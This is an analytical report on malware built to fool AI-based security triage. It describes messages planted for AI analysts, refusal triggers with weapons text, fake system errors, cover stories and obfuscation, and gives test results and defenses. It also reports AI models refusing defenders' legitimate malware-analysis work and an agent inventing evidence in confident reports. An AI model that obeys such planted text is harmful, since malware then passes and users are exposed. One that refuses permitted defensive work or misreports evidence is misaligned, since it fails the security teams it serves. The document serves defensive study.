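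Sources disagree somewhat about what FRUITSHELL is for. Recorded Future's *AI Malware* describes it as a script for penetration testers, whom organizations hire to attack their own systems. Expert Insights' *New AI-Enabled Malware Adapts Its Behavior Mid-Attack* relays Google's description of it as publicly available malware, and Fetterman notes that Google reported it as active in the wild. These descriptions can all be true, because criminals can use a public testing tool too. But a tester might also add such a comment to find out whether it fools a client's AI tools, so the comment alone does not show a criminal purpose.

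In the 15 months after FRUITSHELL first appeared on VirusTotal, Talos found the same comment in nine other scripts, which Fetterman attributes to at least four actors. These actors copied the comment into their own malware, and none of the nine scripts is a variant of FRUITSHELL. Some are simple and others more advanced, and they include a collection that Talos tracks as ROZESHELL.

This is better evidence of intent than Skynet provides. People who copy a comment addressed to AI systems into unrelated malware presumably expect an AI system to read it. The copying is much weaker evidence that the comment works, because adding it takes almost no effort and the people who copied it may never have tested it. The comment also spread slowly for two lines that anyone can paste, appearing in nine scripts in 15 months, though that count covers only exact copies and leaves out reworded versions.

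### The Talos census

Talos has published the largest count so far of malware containing text addressed to AI analysts. Fetterman reports 84 distinct samples, collected from January 2025 through July 2026, in four families that Talos calls FRUITSHELL, PLOTSAFE, HOLLOWCLAD and MANTLEMAZE. A family is a group of samples that share code or other distinctive features. Talos puts all four in a category for malware that embeds natural-language instructions to influence automated analysis. Over that period, Fetterman saw known methods spread between families and simple methods become more advanced.

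*Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) describes the toolkit that Talos uses to find such samples. CAIRN searches information that other systems have already recorded about files, such as extracted strings, sandbox behavior and antivirus labels. It never downloads or runs a suspect file. It has up to 24 search filters, each for a different trace of AI. Most of the filters Fetterman describes search for malware that uses AI, for example by contacting a model provider, but one searches for text explicitly addressed to AI analysis systems.

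CAIRN stores the results in a database and applies pattern-matching rules at three levels:

- The lowest level establishes only that a file contains some trace of AI, such as the address of a model provider.
- The middle level looks for context or combinations of traces that suggest an operational use, and text meant to evade AI analysis counts here.
- The highest level assigns a file to a named malware family on the basis of confirmed features.

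This method suits a census because it is fast and does not depend on whether any detector called the file malicious, so it can find a message even if that message fooled every AI system that read it. But the filter can only find wording it was written to search for, in material that another system managed to extract, so the 84 samples are a minimum. They also do not represent 84 attackers, since one attacker can produce many samples of the same family.

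Talos also tested the messages, and even the most effective techniques got the attacker the desired result in only about 35% of runs. A typical sample in the census would succeed less often. Fetterman describes the approach as easy to add but inconsistent in its effect.

The 35% is also not a strict attack success rate, because an outcome can favor the attacker without a benign verdict. The model might stop before reaching any verdict, which is the aim of the code comment described in ESET's *GuardBreaker*. Talos's figure also counts runs, while a strict rate counts samples. This matters to a defender because the same share of runs can come from a few samples that succeed often or many that succeed occasionally.

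Suppose a team runs ten samples through a model ten times each, and the attacker succeeds in 35 of the 100 runs. If every sample succeeds about 35% of the time, analyzing each file twice and keeping the more severe verdict would cut the attacker's success rate to about 12%, provided the two runs are independent. But the same total could come from three samples that always succeed, a fourth that succeeds half the time, and six that always fail. A second run would then reduce the rate only to 32.5%, and the defender would do better to find out what the successful samples have in common.

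A 35% success rate may satisfy an attacker who spends almost nothing on each attempt. If each attempt had an independent 35% chance of success, an attacker who sent the malware to five organizations would have an 88% chance of succeeding against at least one. However, the message may expose malware that the system would otherwise have missed, because ordinary programs rarely have a reason to tell an AI analyst that they are harmless. Talos searches for such text for this reason. Fetterman argues that the text is always detectable, a claim that depends on the text having to remain readable.

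Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* also found a substantial effect. Cloudflare, which runs websites and small programs for its customers, measured how planted comments affected detection of 100 scripts it had confirmed as malicious or abusive. Some of the seven models tested were fast and cheap, and others were among the most capable available. The most vulnerable model, one of the cheap ones, detected 90% of the scripts without the comments and 67% with them. Under the conditions most favorable to the attacker, detection across all the models fell to 53%.

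The most vulnerable model missed 10% of the scripts even without planted comments. So when a real sample contains a message and receives a benign verdict, the model might have cleared the file without the message.

Check Point's failed test is compatible with Cloudflare's result. Check Point tried one badly written message on two models, while Cloudflare tried planted comments on seven models under a range of conditions. Together with Talos's figure, these results suggest that most simple messages fail against a capable model, but that some combinations of message, file and model succeed often enough to matter.

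### How common such malware is

Public reports often group all AI-related malware together, and most of it has nothing to do with AI triage. For *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined 405 samples from VirusTotal, published research and its own analysis service. It included any malware with AI in its function, delivery or branding, even programs that secretly mine cryptocurrency and whose only link to AI was "ChatGPT" in their file names.

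Unit 42 then searched for the 405 samples in records from its customers' systems. It found 12 of them, or 3%, on customers' computers, and roughly 15 to 20 among files that firewalls and computers had forwarded for analysis. The other samples were mostly demonstrations by researchers, files that companies had submitted to test their own defenses, and ordinary malware with an AI brand name attached. Many of the demonstrations could not have harmed anyone as written. Some connected only to the computer they ran on, and some demanded ransom payments to a Bitcoin address from which nobody can withdraw money.

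The 12 samples that reached customers belong to five families. Seven are versions of the FunkSec ransomware, whose developer compiled them all within six days and probably wrote part of the program with a language model. The most widespread sample, a fake recipe application, appeared at more than 50 organizations. Unit 42 connects the 12 to AI through how they were written or delivered. It mentions no message to an AI analyst in any of them and gives no count of such messages in the full set of 405.

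The Unit 42 data therefore do not show what share of malware targets AI analysis. They do show that a sample's presence in a public collection is weak evidence that anyone used it in an attack. At the same 3% rate, only two or three of Talos's 84 samples would have reached customers. This is only an illustration, because researchers assembled the two collections differently and the collections cover different periods. Unit 42 published its analysis in August 2026, but its customer records end in June 2025, the month Skynet appeared. Talos continued collecting for another 13 months.

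More recent casework also shows how loosely people apply the AI label. From July 2025 to June 2026, Sophos tagged 86 cases from its monitoring service for AI involvement. After reviewing each one, it confirmed only 34 as adversarial AI activity, and its analysts identified four more by other means. These 38 cases include a backdoor delivered through a fake Claude website and remote-control malware built with an AI coding agent. Malware addressed an AI analyst in at most 38 cases, and probably in far fewer.

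VirusTotal's daily intake adds up to more than a billion files over the 19 months of the Talos census. Dividing the 84 samples Talos found by a billion would not give a true rate, because many of those files are harmless and Talos did not check each one for messages to AI. But even if Talos missed 99 of every 100 such samples, the total would be about 8,400, so messages to AI analysts are rare in malware.

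### Attempts and successes

There is strong evidence that some malware authors want to influence AI analysis. Skynet's message has no other plausible use, even if its author meant it partly as a joke, and at least four other actors adopted the comment used in FRUITSHELL. Talos and Cloudflare both found in tests that such messages can have an effect, but their results cover only the setups they built. A commercial product may add sandbox results, the sender's history or fixed rules, any of which could stop a wrong answer from taking effect. It may also use a weaker model than the researchers did.

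No publicly documented case shows a deployed triage product clearing malware because of a message in the file. Check Point's own AI system recognized the attempt to manipulate it when it analyzed Skynet. This is the only well-described encounter between real malware of this kind and a security company's AI system. Unit 42 reports that Palo Alto Networks' products blocked every attempt to deliver a sample to a customer, but none of the 12 samples found on customers' computers is known to contain such a message, so the report offers little evidence about whether these messages work.

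The lack of a documented success is only moderately reassuring. A company that catches an attempt has an interesting sample to write about, but if the attempt succeeds, the file is marked benign and an analyst may never open it. To show that the message caused the verdict, someone would have to discover later that the file was malicious, recover what the model had read, and rerun the analysis without the message. Few organizations would have both the records and a reason to look.

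## Malware that tries to make the analysis stop

If a triage system lets a file through when the model returns no verdict, malware can get past it by preventing a verdict. In 2026 researchers found several pieces of malware containing text that seems meant to do this. Some of the text imitates error messages so that the model gives up on its task. Other text mentions subjects that models have rules against helping with, such as nuclear weapons.

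### How a missing verdict becomes a pass

The software that calls the model looks for a label in a fixed place in the reply. Sometimes there is no label, because the model declines the task, takes too long, or writes something the software cannot parse. The developer has to decide beforehand whether the system then fails open, letting the item through, or fails closed, holding it until something else has checked it. Failing open is tempting because an outage at the model's provider could otherwise stop all incoming mail.

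A system can also fail open by accident. If the software raises an alert only when the label is "malicious", a refusal raises no alert and the file passes. Monitoring tools may not detect the failure either, because the provider's service was working and returned a reply. Cohen (2026), in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, an analysis for the software security company JFrog, says the weakness that refusal triggers exploit is that a scanner treats a missing answer as a finding that nothing is wrong.

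Some malware also appears designed to fill the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. ESET mentions a JavaScript package whose main file repeated one short phrase tens of thousands of times before the malicious code, apparently to keep the model from reaching that code. A system that cuts off long files without reporting it might then judge the file benign based only on the part it read.

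### Fabricated failures in macOS.Gaslight

A macOS program uploaded to VirusTotal on May 22, 2026, steals browser data, command histories and the file where macOS stores passwords, and gives its operator remote control of the machine. *macOS.Gaslight* (2026), from SentinelOne's research group SentinelLABS, reports that the program contains 38 fabricated system messages. Some describe expired credentials, a lack of memory, a full disk or repeated failures, and others are false warnings about security flaws. The formatting around the messages imitates the markers a triage system might use to separate its own instructions from the sample's contents.

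Unlike a refusal trigger, a fabricated failure gives the model false information about the system it is running in, so that stopping looks like a sensible response to a technical problem. SentinelLABS thinks the aim was to make an AI agent abort its analysis, cut it short or refuse to continue. Agents that work in many steps are probably the most exposed because they routinely read error messages from their tools and decide whether to continue, whereas a model that receives one request per file has less work to abandon.

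The defender can easily verify these claims. The software that runs the agent can check whether its credentials have expired and how much memory is left. If an agent stops and reports a full disk when the disk is half empty, the file deserves a much closer look. A refusal can't be checked this way because it is a real decision by the model or its provider.

SentinelLABS attributes the program with high confidence to a cluster of activity aligned with North Korea, because Apple's detection rules place it in a malware family that SentinelLABS links to North Korean operations. SentinelLABS analyzed the program without running it, and its report names no victim. The report is good evidence of what the malware's author intended, but it describes no test of the messages on a triage system and so doesn't show whether they work.

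### Refusal triggers in the Shai-Hulud campaign

The Shai-Hulud malware spreads through packages, the ready-made pieces of code that programmers download from public registries such as npm (for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python). It steals passwords and access keys from programmers' computers and from the servers that build software, then uses them to publish more infected packages. A criminal group called TeamPCP released the malware's source code and offered a prize for the largest attack made with it. Dataminr, a company that tracks threats in public data, dates the release to May 12, 2026.

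After that release, OX Security's *Shai-Hulud Goes Open Source* gave the first report of a refusal trigger connected to this malware. The trigger was a string meant to stop Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, from analyzing the material, and it was in the GitHub account of someone who had copied and extended the leaked code. OX Security suspected that this person was linked to TeamPCP, partly because both liked cats, but said it was too early to tell. Dataminr later attributed the strings to TeamPCP itself, and SentinelLABS wrote that the leaked code contained one, but this evidence does not establish either claim.

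The evidence from June is better. Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* describes a variant named Hades, whose main file opens with a long comment containing fake system instructions and text on subjects that models refuse to discuss. The infected packages included six that biologists use to analyze genetic and patient data, and others with names likely to attract people who build AI tools. By then Socket, which scans packages for malware, had counted 471 infected package versions in the wider campaign, but it does not say how many contained the comment.

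The attackers seem to have tried both approaches. According to ESET, the security company StepSecurity found a prompt in the same campaign instructing models to report the package as clean.

OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities, attributes Hades to TeamPCP. That may be right, but anyone could have adapted the code after the leak in May. The OSV record also states that the comment makes AI scanners skip the file entirely, but it describes no test. Socket more cautiously says the comment can cause refusals or confusion in "weak pipelines" that don't separate the file from their own instructions. Socket's own AI scanner correctly described one malicious package from the campaign, but that package did not include the file with the comment, so the result doesn't show that the scanner could resist it.

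### Testing a trigger on current models

Cohen tested several models on a Shai-Hulud sample from npm that opened with text resembling classified documents about weapons. He gave them the same file through chatbots, APIs, a coding agent and a local installation. Claude refused in every setup. Gemini identified the malware in its chatbot, but its API blocked the response. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen read the whole file and reported both the malicious code and the planted text.

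Gemini's split result suggests that the outcome depended more on the safety filters around the model than on the model's skill. Companies often place a filter, or guardrail, outside the model to check its inputs and outputs. Cohen watched some of the blocked replies appear on screen. The model had begun to point out the suspicious code, and even the planted text, when the guardrail replaced the unfinished analysis with a refusal.

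Refusal triggers may be more dependable than planted instructions, because a guardrail can react to a forbidden subject whatever the model has concluded. The best planted instructions succeeded in about 35% of the runs that Fetterman reports. But Cohen tested one refusal-trigger file and doesn't say how many runs he did, so his result does not establish a success rate. He also expects results to change as companies adjust their guardrails.

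The test shows an effect on real AI products, including Claude's chatbot and Claude Code, but not that a deployed malware scanner let the file through. For that to happen, a scanner would have to use an affected model, treat the refusal as a pass, and have no other check that caught the file.

### GuardBreaker

ESET found the same idea, which it named GuardBreaker, in a script that the Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 used against a target in Ukraine. A comment in the script contained a request for help with a nuclear weapon. The attribution is fairly strong because the script downloads and installs MATCHBOIL, a program that fetches further malware and that only this group uses.

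*Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (Markovic, 2026) reported the finding on August 31. The group usually attacks transport and energy organizations and has handed victims over to Sandworm, a hacking unit linked to Russian military intelligence. Ukraine's national cybersecurity team had already described the infection chain in July.

ESET infers that the attackers expected an AI system among the target's defenses. The group's other recent malware supports this, since it checked for two analysis tools that human experts use. But adding a comment takes so little effort that the group may have included it just in case the target used AI. ESET does not report that the comment stopped any product.

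### Safety rules that block defenders

Model makers set the rules that these attackers exploit because a chatbot that explained weapons or working malware to anyone who asked would help people do serious harm. But malware analysts have to show the model the same kind of material that attackers would, and the model often cannot distinguish the two.

Language models sometimes refuse defenders' requests even when nobody has planted a trigger. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests that students sent to language models while defending computer networks in a US competition. The models refused 12.2% of all requests and 34.3% of those about malware analysis, but none about reading logs. Vague answers that avoided the useful details counted as refusals. The models refused 30.5% of requests with words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2%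 of the rest.

The models also refused more often when students said they had permission (21.8% of the time, against 11.6% without such a statement). When the researchers removed these statements from refused requests, the rate for the same tasks fell to 13.7%. Part of that fall could be chance, because a model whose answers vary will accept some requests it refused the first time. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to associate claims of permission with attempts to trick them. They worry that an automated system whose instructions describe it as an authorized security agent could meet more refusals for that reason, though they did not test one.

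The three models in the study date from 2024, so the exact rates are out of date, but the problem remains. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, discovered with the help of its own model-based triage that an AI agent had broken into its systems. To reconstruct the intrusion, it had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions, including real attack commands. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the guardrails of commercial models blocked its requests for this analysis. Fortune (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused a large part of the work. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own machines, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

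This is the clearest case of refusals getting in the way of a real investigation, and it involved no trigger. Hugging Face added that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on commercial models. Cisco Talos goes further and argues that defenders should control their own safeguards, calling the burden of refusals a "safety penalty" that attackers don't face.

AI companies have responded by giving defenders special access. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber program gives verified security professionals GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refuses fewer security requests. Anthropic blocks some high-risk uses by default but lets defenders apply for an exemption through its Cyber Verification Program. These programs should help with cases like Hugging Face's, where the material was about hacking and the provider could not tell who was asking.

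They may help much less against planted triggers. The text in GuardBreaker and in Cohen's sample is about weapons, and an exemption for security work doesn't necessarily relax the rules on weapons. There is no obvious reason for it to, since malware analysts don't need instructions for building a bomb. Even when the customer is verified, the file still comes from a stranger.

A more direct remedy would be to base refusals on the user's request and the content of the answer. A verdict of "malicious" with two sentences about a disguised script would not help anyone build a weapon, even if the script contains a request for such help. The deleted replies in Cohen's test suggest that some models can already write such an answer. But a user could put a harmful question in a file and ask the model to "analyze" it, so a provider that ignored forbidden subjects in files would have to check the model's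 answers more carefully and accept that it would sometimes block harmless answers and allow harmful ones.

### A refusal as a reason to investigate

Security teams can act without waiting for model makers. Cohen advises them to treat a refusal as a missing result and send the file to conventional scanning, a sandbox or a person. Like Fetterman, he also treats text written to manipulate an analyzer as a warning sign. But harmless files, such as collections of AI safety test questions and research on these attacks, can also contain refusal triggers.

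Conventional checks can work well here because they don't depend on what the text means. The sample in Cohen's test was presented as containing only type definitions, which describe data and do nothing by themselves, but it ran a program on installation, which a simple rule can detect. Endor Labs' *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens* reports that the six biology packages appeared within a minute on June 8, and that the company quarantined all of them within half an hour. The attackers had uploaded them with a tool that Python programmers don't normally use for that purpose, and comments in the file could not hide this warning sign.

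Conventional scanners also miss malware. On June 23, a month after macOS.Gaslight was uploaded to VirusTotal, the site's engines that examine files without running them still did not detect it. Apple had added a detection rule by then, but it recognized only that exact file, so a slightly changed copy would have escaped it. A team that relied on those engines to catch whatever its AI model refused to analyze would have missed this program. Markovic quotes Juraj Janosik, head of AI at ESET, recommending a combination of checks, including sandboxes and the reputation of a file's source. Janosik notes that some of these are cheaper and more reliable than a complex AI model.

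Sending every refusal to a person takes staff time, and an attacker can increase the amount needed. ESET warns that attackers could deliberately push AI agents towards actions that need human review, to cause delays. Suppose a company checks 10,000 files a day, 100 of them malicious, and its model refuses 30 of the malicious files and 198 of the harmless ones. About 13% of the refused files are then malicious, compared with 1% of all files, so a refusal is a useful warning. At ten minutes per file, reviewing all 228 refused files takes 38 hours of work a day.

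If an attacker now sends in 1,000 harmless files that all cause refusals, the review takes about 205 hours, and only 2.4% of the refused files are malicious. The extra files make a refusal a much weaker sign of malware and add to the reviewers' work. How easily an attacker could do this depends on the system. Anyone can email a company or publish a package, but placing 1,000 files on employees' computers is much harder.

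Defenders can reduce manual review by having software handle most refusals. Cisco Talos describes a gateway that detects a refusal and passes the request to a smaller model under the defender's control. If that model settled 95% of the 1,228 refused files, people would have to review about 61, which would take about ten hours. Running a model privately removes the provider's guardrail, but the model may still refuse some requests because of its training. In the study by Campbell and colleagues, the openly available model still refused 6.6% of requests. The smaller model also needs to be tested as thoroughly as the main one, because an attacker who can cause a refusal can choose which model judges the file.

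Cisco Talos also advises teams to measure how often their models refuse. A sudden rise could mean that the provider has changed its rules or that someone is planting triggers, and teams should be able to tell which by examining the refused files. If a system holds refused files, a flood of them does no harm beyond delay. That delay is usually tolerable for a new software package, which a programmer can often do without for a day, but holding a thousand emails may disrupt a business more than the malware would have.

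## False explanations and disguised code

An attacker can mislead the model about the file it is analyzing, without planting commands or refusal triggers. The attacker can add a cover story that gives the suspicious evidence an innocent explanation, or hide the evidence through obfuscation, which rewrites code so that it does the same thing but is harder to read.

A cover story can succeed even when the triage system extracts all the relevant evidence from a program. The model may detect that the program records keystrokes but wrongly classify this as legitimate. If the code is obfuscated, the model may never detect the keystroke recording. Better tools for extracting and simplifying code therefore help against obfuscation, but not against a cover story, because it leaves the program's behavior visible.

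False explanations and disguised code can mislead even a model that ignores every command in a file, because neither needs to contain a command. *Reasoning Hijacking* (2026) found a related weakness in other uses of language models, where false decision criteria got past defenses designed to detect a change in the model's goal.

### The ALIBI experiment

Choi and colleagues tested a cover story in their September 2026 study, ALIBI. They gave each malware file a small block of data that never runs and that describes the program as a legitimate security product whose work would explain its suspicious features. They did not change the code or the list of imported functions.

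The malware consisted of 50 Windows programs and 40 Linux programs from MalwareBazaar, a public collection. All three models were tested on the 35 Windows programs that Gemini 2.5 Pro had labeled malicious before they were altered, with one request per altered file.

| Model | Malicious | Suspicious or unknown | Benign | Strict success rate | Soft success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 1 | 30 | 85.7% | 88.6% |
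| GPT-5.5 Pro | 10 | 25 | 0 | 0% | 71.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20 | 15 | 0 | 0% | 42.9% |

Choi and colleagues also planted direct commands in the same 35 files, and Gemini classified none of them as benign, although it had accepted the false explanation six times out of seven. The study gives little detail about the commands, and better-written ones might have worked more often, as the most effective messages in Cisco Talos's tests did. But the gap is large, and both results come from the same model and files.

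The story was more effective when it explained the file's suspicious features. In a preliminary test on Gemini, a general assurance that the file was harmless changed 40% of the malicious verdicts to benign, while a story that accounted for those features changed 82.9%. The story was less effective on Linux malware, much of which resembled programs that hijack internet-connected devices. A security product has less reason to look like such a program, and Choi and colleagues attribute the difference to this poorer fit. Gemini called 16 of the 40 altered Linux files benign, while GPT-5.5 Pro gave a non-malicious verdict to one and Claude Opus 4.7 to three. However, the Linux malware may also have been easier to recognize, and the study does not separate the two explanations.

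These samples are small. With 30 successes in 35 attempts, the true rate for similar files could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 94%. A result of zero doesn't show that a model is never fooled, because a model that calls 8% of such files benign would still call none of 35 benign about one time in 20. However, a second run of the attack on Gemini produced 29 benign verdicts instead of 30, so the large effect was not a fluke of a single run.

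The test also covers only part of a defense. The models received extracted evidence but no record of what the programs did when they ran, and Choi and colleagues do not claim that the attack gets past sandboxes, signature checks or human analysts. They did not change the code that runs, but they also did not run the altered files to confirm that the malware still worked.

### Lower verdicts and lower confidence

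GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 prevented the worst outcome, but GPT-5.5 Pro rated 25 of the 35 files below malicious, which could help the attacker by delaying their review.

The cover story may not have caused all of these lower verdicts. Choi and colleagues selected the 35 files because Gemini had labeled them malicious. They then counted any non-malicious verdict from another model as a downgrade, even if that model had not labeled the unaltered file malicious. GPT-5.5 Pro labeled nine of the study's files suspicious both before and after the attack. Any of those nine that are among the 35 count as downgrades, although their label never changed. The soft rates for GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude are therefore less certain than Gemini's.

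The confidence scores are better evidence because they allow a comparison of each model with itself. Each model gave a score from 0 to 1 with its verdict. GPT-5.5 Pro's confidence fell by 0.074 on the 10 files it labeled malicious both before and after the attack. Claude's fell by 0.019 on its 20 such files. Both drops were larger than chance would easily explain. Gemini's confidence did not change on the four files it still called malicious.

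Suppose a SOC automatically quarantines files that the model labels malicious with a confidence of at least 0.90. A drop of 0.074 would take a file from 0.95 to about 0.88, so the file would wait for a person to review it. Monitoring that recorded only the labels would show no change. Claude's smaller drop would matter only for files close to the threshold. The confidence scores are what the models wrote when asked, and do not measure how likely the models were to be right.

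### Why reassurance gets less scrutiny

A separate experiment suggests why an innocent explanation is effective. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) had language models look for security flaws in C and C++ code using notes from an analysis program. Some notes were false assurances that a flawed function contained the missing safety check, and others were false alarms that a repaired function lacked the check it now had. The study tested 11 model configurations on 916 pairs of flawed and repaired functions.

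False assurances lowered detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy. One model, deepseek-chat, disputed false alarms in 80% of its answers but false assurances in only 28%. Yet when the researchers asked it separately to check each claim against the code, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. The model could therefore catch most of the false assurances, but it usually did not check them unless asked.

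Liu and Gao suggest, without claiming to have proved it, that the model tends to look for something when told it is missing and to move on when told it is present. The pattern has exceptions, such as another model, qwen-plus, which disputed false assurances somewhat more often than false alarms.

The comparison with malware is imperfect, because the notes appeared to come from the defender's own tool. A suspect file's description of itself deserves less trust, and some models do treat it that way. When Claude Opus 4.7 kept its verdict that a file was malicious in the ALIBI test, it often cited the cover story as a further reason for suspicion. It pointed out that legitimate products rarely contain text that defends them to analysts, and it compared the imported functions with what the claimed product would need.

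### Telling the model to verify

Choi and colleagues tried to get the same caution from Gemini by telling it that the file's strings and metadata were attacker-controlled and that any claims in them about the file needed verification. The instruction did not mention cover stories. Benign verdicts fell from 29 of the 35 files to 15, and total non-malicious verdicts, including benign ones, fell from 31 to 22. Gemini's verdict did not get worse on any file.

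That is an improvement for a change that takes almost no effort, but 43% of the malware still passed as benign, possibly in part because the model had little to check the file's claims against. For example, the evidence builder did not supply the result of a signature check, so the model could only compare the claims with each other, the rest of the extracted evidence and information about the product from its training.

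All 90 files in the study were malware, so it could not measure how often the instruction would make Gemini flag harmless software. An instruction that made the model suspicious of everything would also have reduced the benign verdicts. Genuine security products would be the most informative test, because they have many of the same features as the malware and the cover story's false claims are true of them. *Multi-View Decompilation for LLM-Based Malware Classification* (2026) shows one way to include harmless software. Its benchmark has 50 malicious programs and 50 harmless ones that encrypt data, monitor processes or use the network, so it can measure both missed malware and false alarms.

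Liu and Gao's results are another reason for caution about instructions. They tried several ways of presenting the notes on a small set of functions. The best one, which recast the assurances as claims to verify, raised detection under false assurances from 64% to 82%. On new functions it raised detection only from 38% to 45%, a gain that could easily be chance. Choosing the best of several wordings on a small set tends to exaggerate the benefit. This is less of a concern for Choi and colleagues' result because they did not tune their instruction to the attack, but they too tested it on a single small set of files.

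A separate request to check each claim worked better than any instruction in the main request. The model that looked for flaws then received the confirmed claims and a list of those the code contradicted. On 300 new pairs of functions, this raised deepseek-chat's detection under false assurances from 54% to 66%, with no loss when the claims were true. The gain for qwen-plus was half as large and may have been due to chance. Withholding the refuted claims helped less than showing them labeled as refuted.

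Liu and Gao also describe a study of false safety claims in code comments, also called ALIBI. In that study, keeping unverifiable comments away from the model protected it better than telling it to distrust them. Liu and Gao cite a conflicting result from a test on 100 samples, in which misleading comments had no significant effect on leading models.

### Checking claims outside the model

Choi and colleagues conclude that triage systems need provenance checks, which test a claim about a file's origin before the model uses it. They think the underlying mistake is treating strings inside a program as facts about the program. If a file is labeled as coming from a certain company, ordinary software can check whether it has a valid digital signature and whether the signer is that company. It can also compare the file's name, size and version with those of the company's real products. The evidence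 builder would then mark the claim as verified, unverified or contradicted, so the model would not have to infer whether it is true.

The defense test by Choi and colleagues only partly supports this argument. It shows that one instruction was not enough, but they did not build or test a system with provenance checks. Such checks would also leave many legitimate programs unverified, since small developers often do not sign their software. Choi and colleagues accept that a cautious system may label uncertain files suspicious, but they want to prevent benign verdicts based on an unverified explanation.

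*When Binaries Talk Back* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested a related check on where evidence comes from. One planted string can appear in a list of strings, in the decompiled code and in a tool's summary. A system that counts these appearances separately will treat a single source as three pieces of evidence for the same claim.

One study compared two rules for deciding which claims in a model's draft report to accept, using 20 specially built programs and two models. The first rule counted each record separately and accepted 23 of 40 false claims. The second grouped the records by origin first and accepted none of the false claims, while still accepting all 40 properly supported ones. In a further test with three real analysis tools and 16 more programs, the first rule accepted all 32 false claims, while the second accepted none and again kept every supported claim.

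These results are encouraging because the rule worked on the same drafts regardless of the models' conclusions. But the test programs came with exact records of which evidence shared an origin, and a working SOC would have to work that out itself. Santos-Grueiro also focuses mainly on false signs of dangerous behavior, such as text suggesting that a program steals passwords. Grouping evidence by origin would stop repeated claims that a program is harmless from counting several times, but a single plausible explanation could still mislead the model.

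### What obfuscation does to verdicts

Obfuscation is much older than language models, and legitimate companies use it to protect their software from copying. It ranges from replacing meaningful names with meaningless ones to rearranging the order in which a program's steps appear. *Evaluating LLMs for Obfuscation Detection and Classification in Android Apps* (2026) found that language models recognized obfuscated Android code much better than existing rule-based tools did. But *CASHEWS* (2026), a paper on malicious JavaScript packages, assumes that harmless packages contain many of the same patterns, so obfuscation alone is poor evidence of malice.

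In *Digital Camouflage*, Böke and Torka (2025) measured how compiler-added obfuscation affects models' verdicts. They took 40 short C functions, 20 with a security flaw and 20 without, and applied four common transformations. Three models classified each function as secure or insecure before and after obfuscation. Each model answered three times, and the majority answer counted.

| Model | Flawed functions caught (of 20), before → after | Safe functions wrongly flagged (of 20), before → after |
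|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 17 → 16 | 5 → 15 |
| Gemini Flash 2.5 | 15 → 16 | 8 → 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 → 18 | 8 → 14 |

In Böke and Torka's tests, obfuscation made the models flag many more safe functions as flawed. The models caught about as many of the flawed functions as before, or more. ChatGPT-4o's accuracy fell from 80% to 52.5%, almost entirely because of false alarms. These results contradict Böke and Torka's statement that obfuscation pushed the models towards calling flawed functions benign.

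The study's design may have contributed to this, because the request that accompanied the altered code described it as obfuscated, which could have made the models more suspicious. The functions were also ordinary code with or without mistakes, although the paper's subtitle refers to malware detection. The study is good evidence that obfuscation made these 2024 and 2025 models less able to tell safe code from unsafe code, but weak evidence about whether obfuscated malware passes as benign.

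*A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied 19 obfuscation techniques to flawed code in four programming languages and tested 15 models and two coding agents. The overall numbers of flaws found and missed changed little. Obfuscation hid some flaws but made others easier to find, perhaps by removing misleading names and comments.

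Virtualization was much more effective than the average technique. It translates a program into an invented instruction set and adds an interpreter to run it, so the original steps no longer appear in the code. On one set of C programs, it cut the share of flaws that DeepSeek-V3 identified from 17% to 1%. Li and colleagues tested only flawed code, so they couldn't measure whether the models also raised more false alarms.

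### The cost of reading disguised code

Models can undo a lot of obfuscation if they have tools and time. An analyst at G DATA needed about six hours to work out how to decrypt one difficult malware sample. GPT 5.1 and Sonnet 4.6 each produced a working script to decrypt it in 30 minutes. *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026) found that language models handled unfamiliar obfuscation in malware better than rule-based tools did, but needed specialized training to recover the program's logic reliably.

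Elastic Security Labs' *The Cost of Understanding* measured how much effort a model needs to analyze disguised code. The company gave Claude Opus 4.6 a professional disassembler and asked it to recover a password from a small test program without running it. The unprotected version took two minutes and cost $0.43. The model solved four of the six single-transformation versions it could attempt, but none of the seven with the heaviest combinations of transformations. Overall, successful attempts cost $2.39 on average and failures $4.83. Several planted prompts had no effect on the model, which supports the view that current models resist commands better than they resist other kinds of deception.

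Recovering a password is harder than deciding whether a file is dangerous, so triage would often cost less. But even at $0.43 per file, analyzing everything VirusTotal receives in a day would cost more than $860,000. A SOC can afford this analysis only for files that a cheaper check has already flagged, and a false explanation may cause that check to classify a malicious file as benign.

In tests by the security company Quarkslab, agents based on Claude models never undid the heavier protections. Instead, they ran the relevant parts of the program and read the result. The agent also raised a serious false alarm. Quarkslab had added harmless code that checks whether someone is tampering with a program, and the agent repeatedly described it as typical of spyware or remote-control malware, sometimes with invented evidence. Its reports sounded equally confident whether right or wrong.

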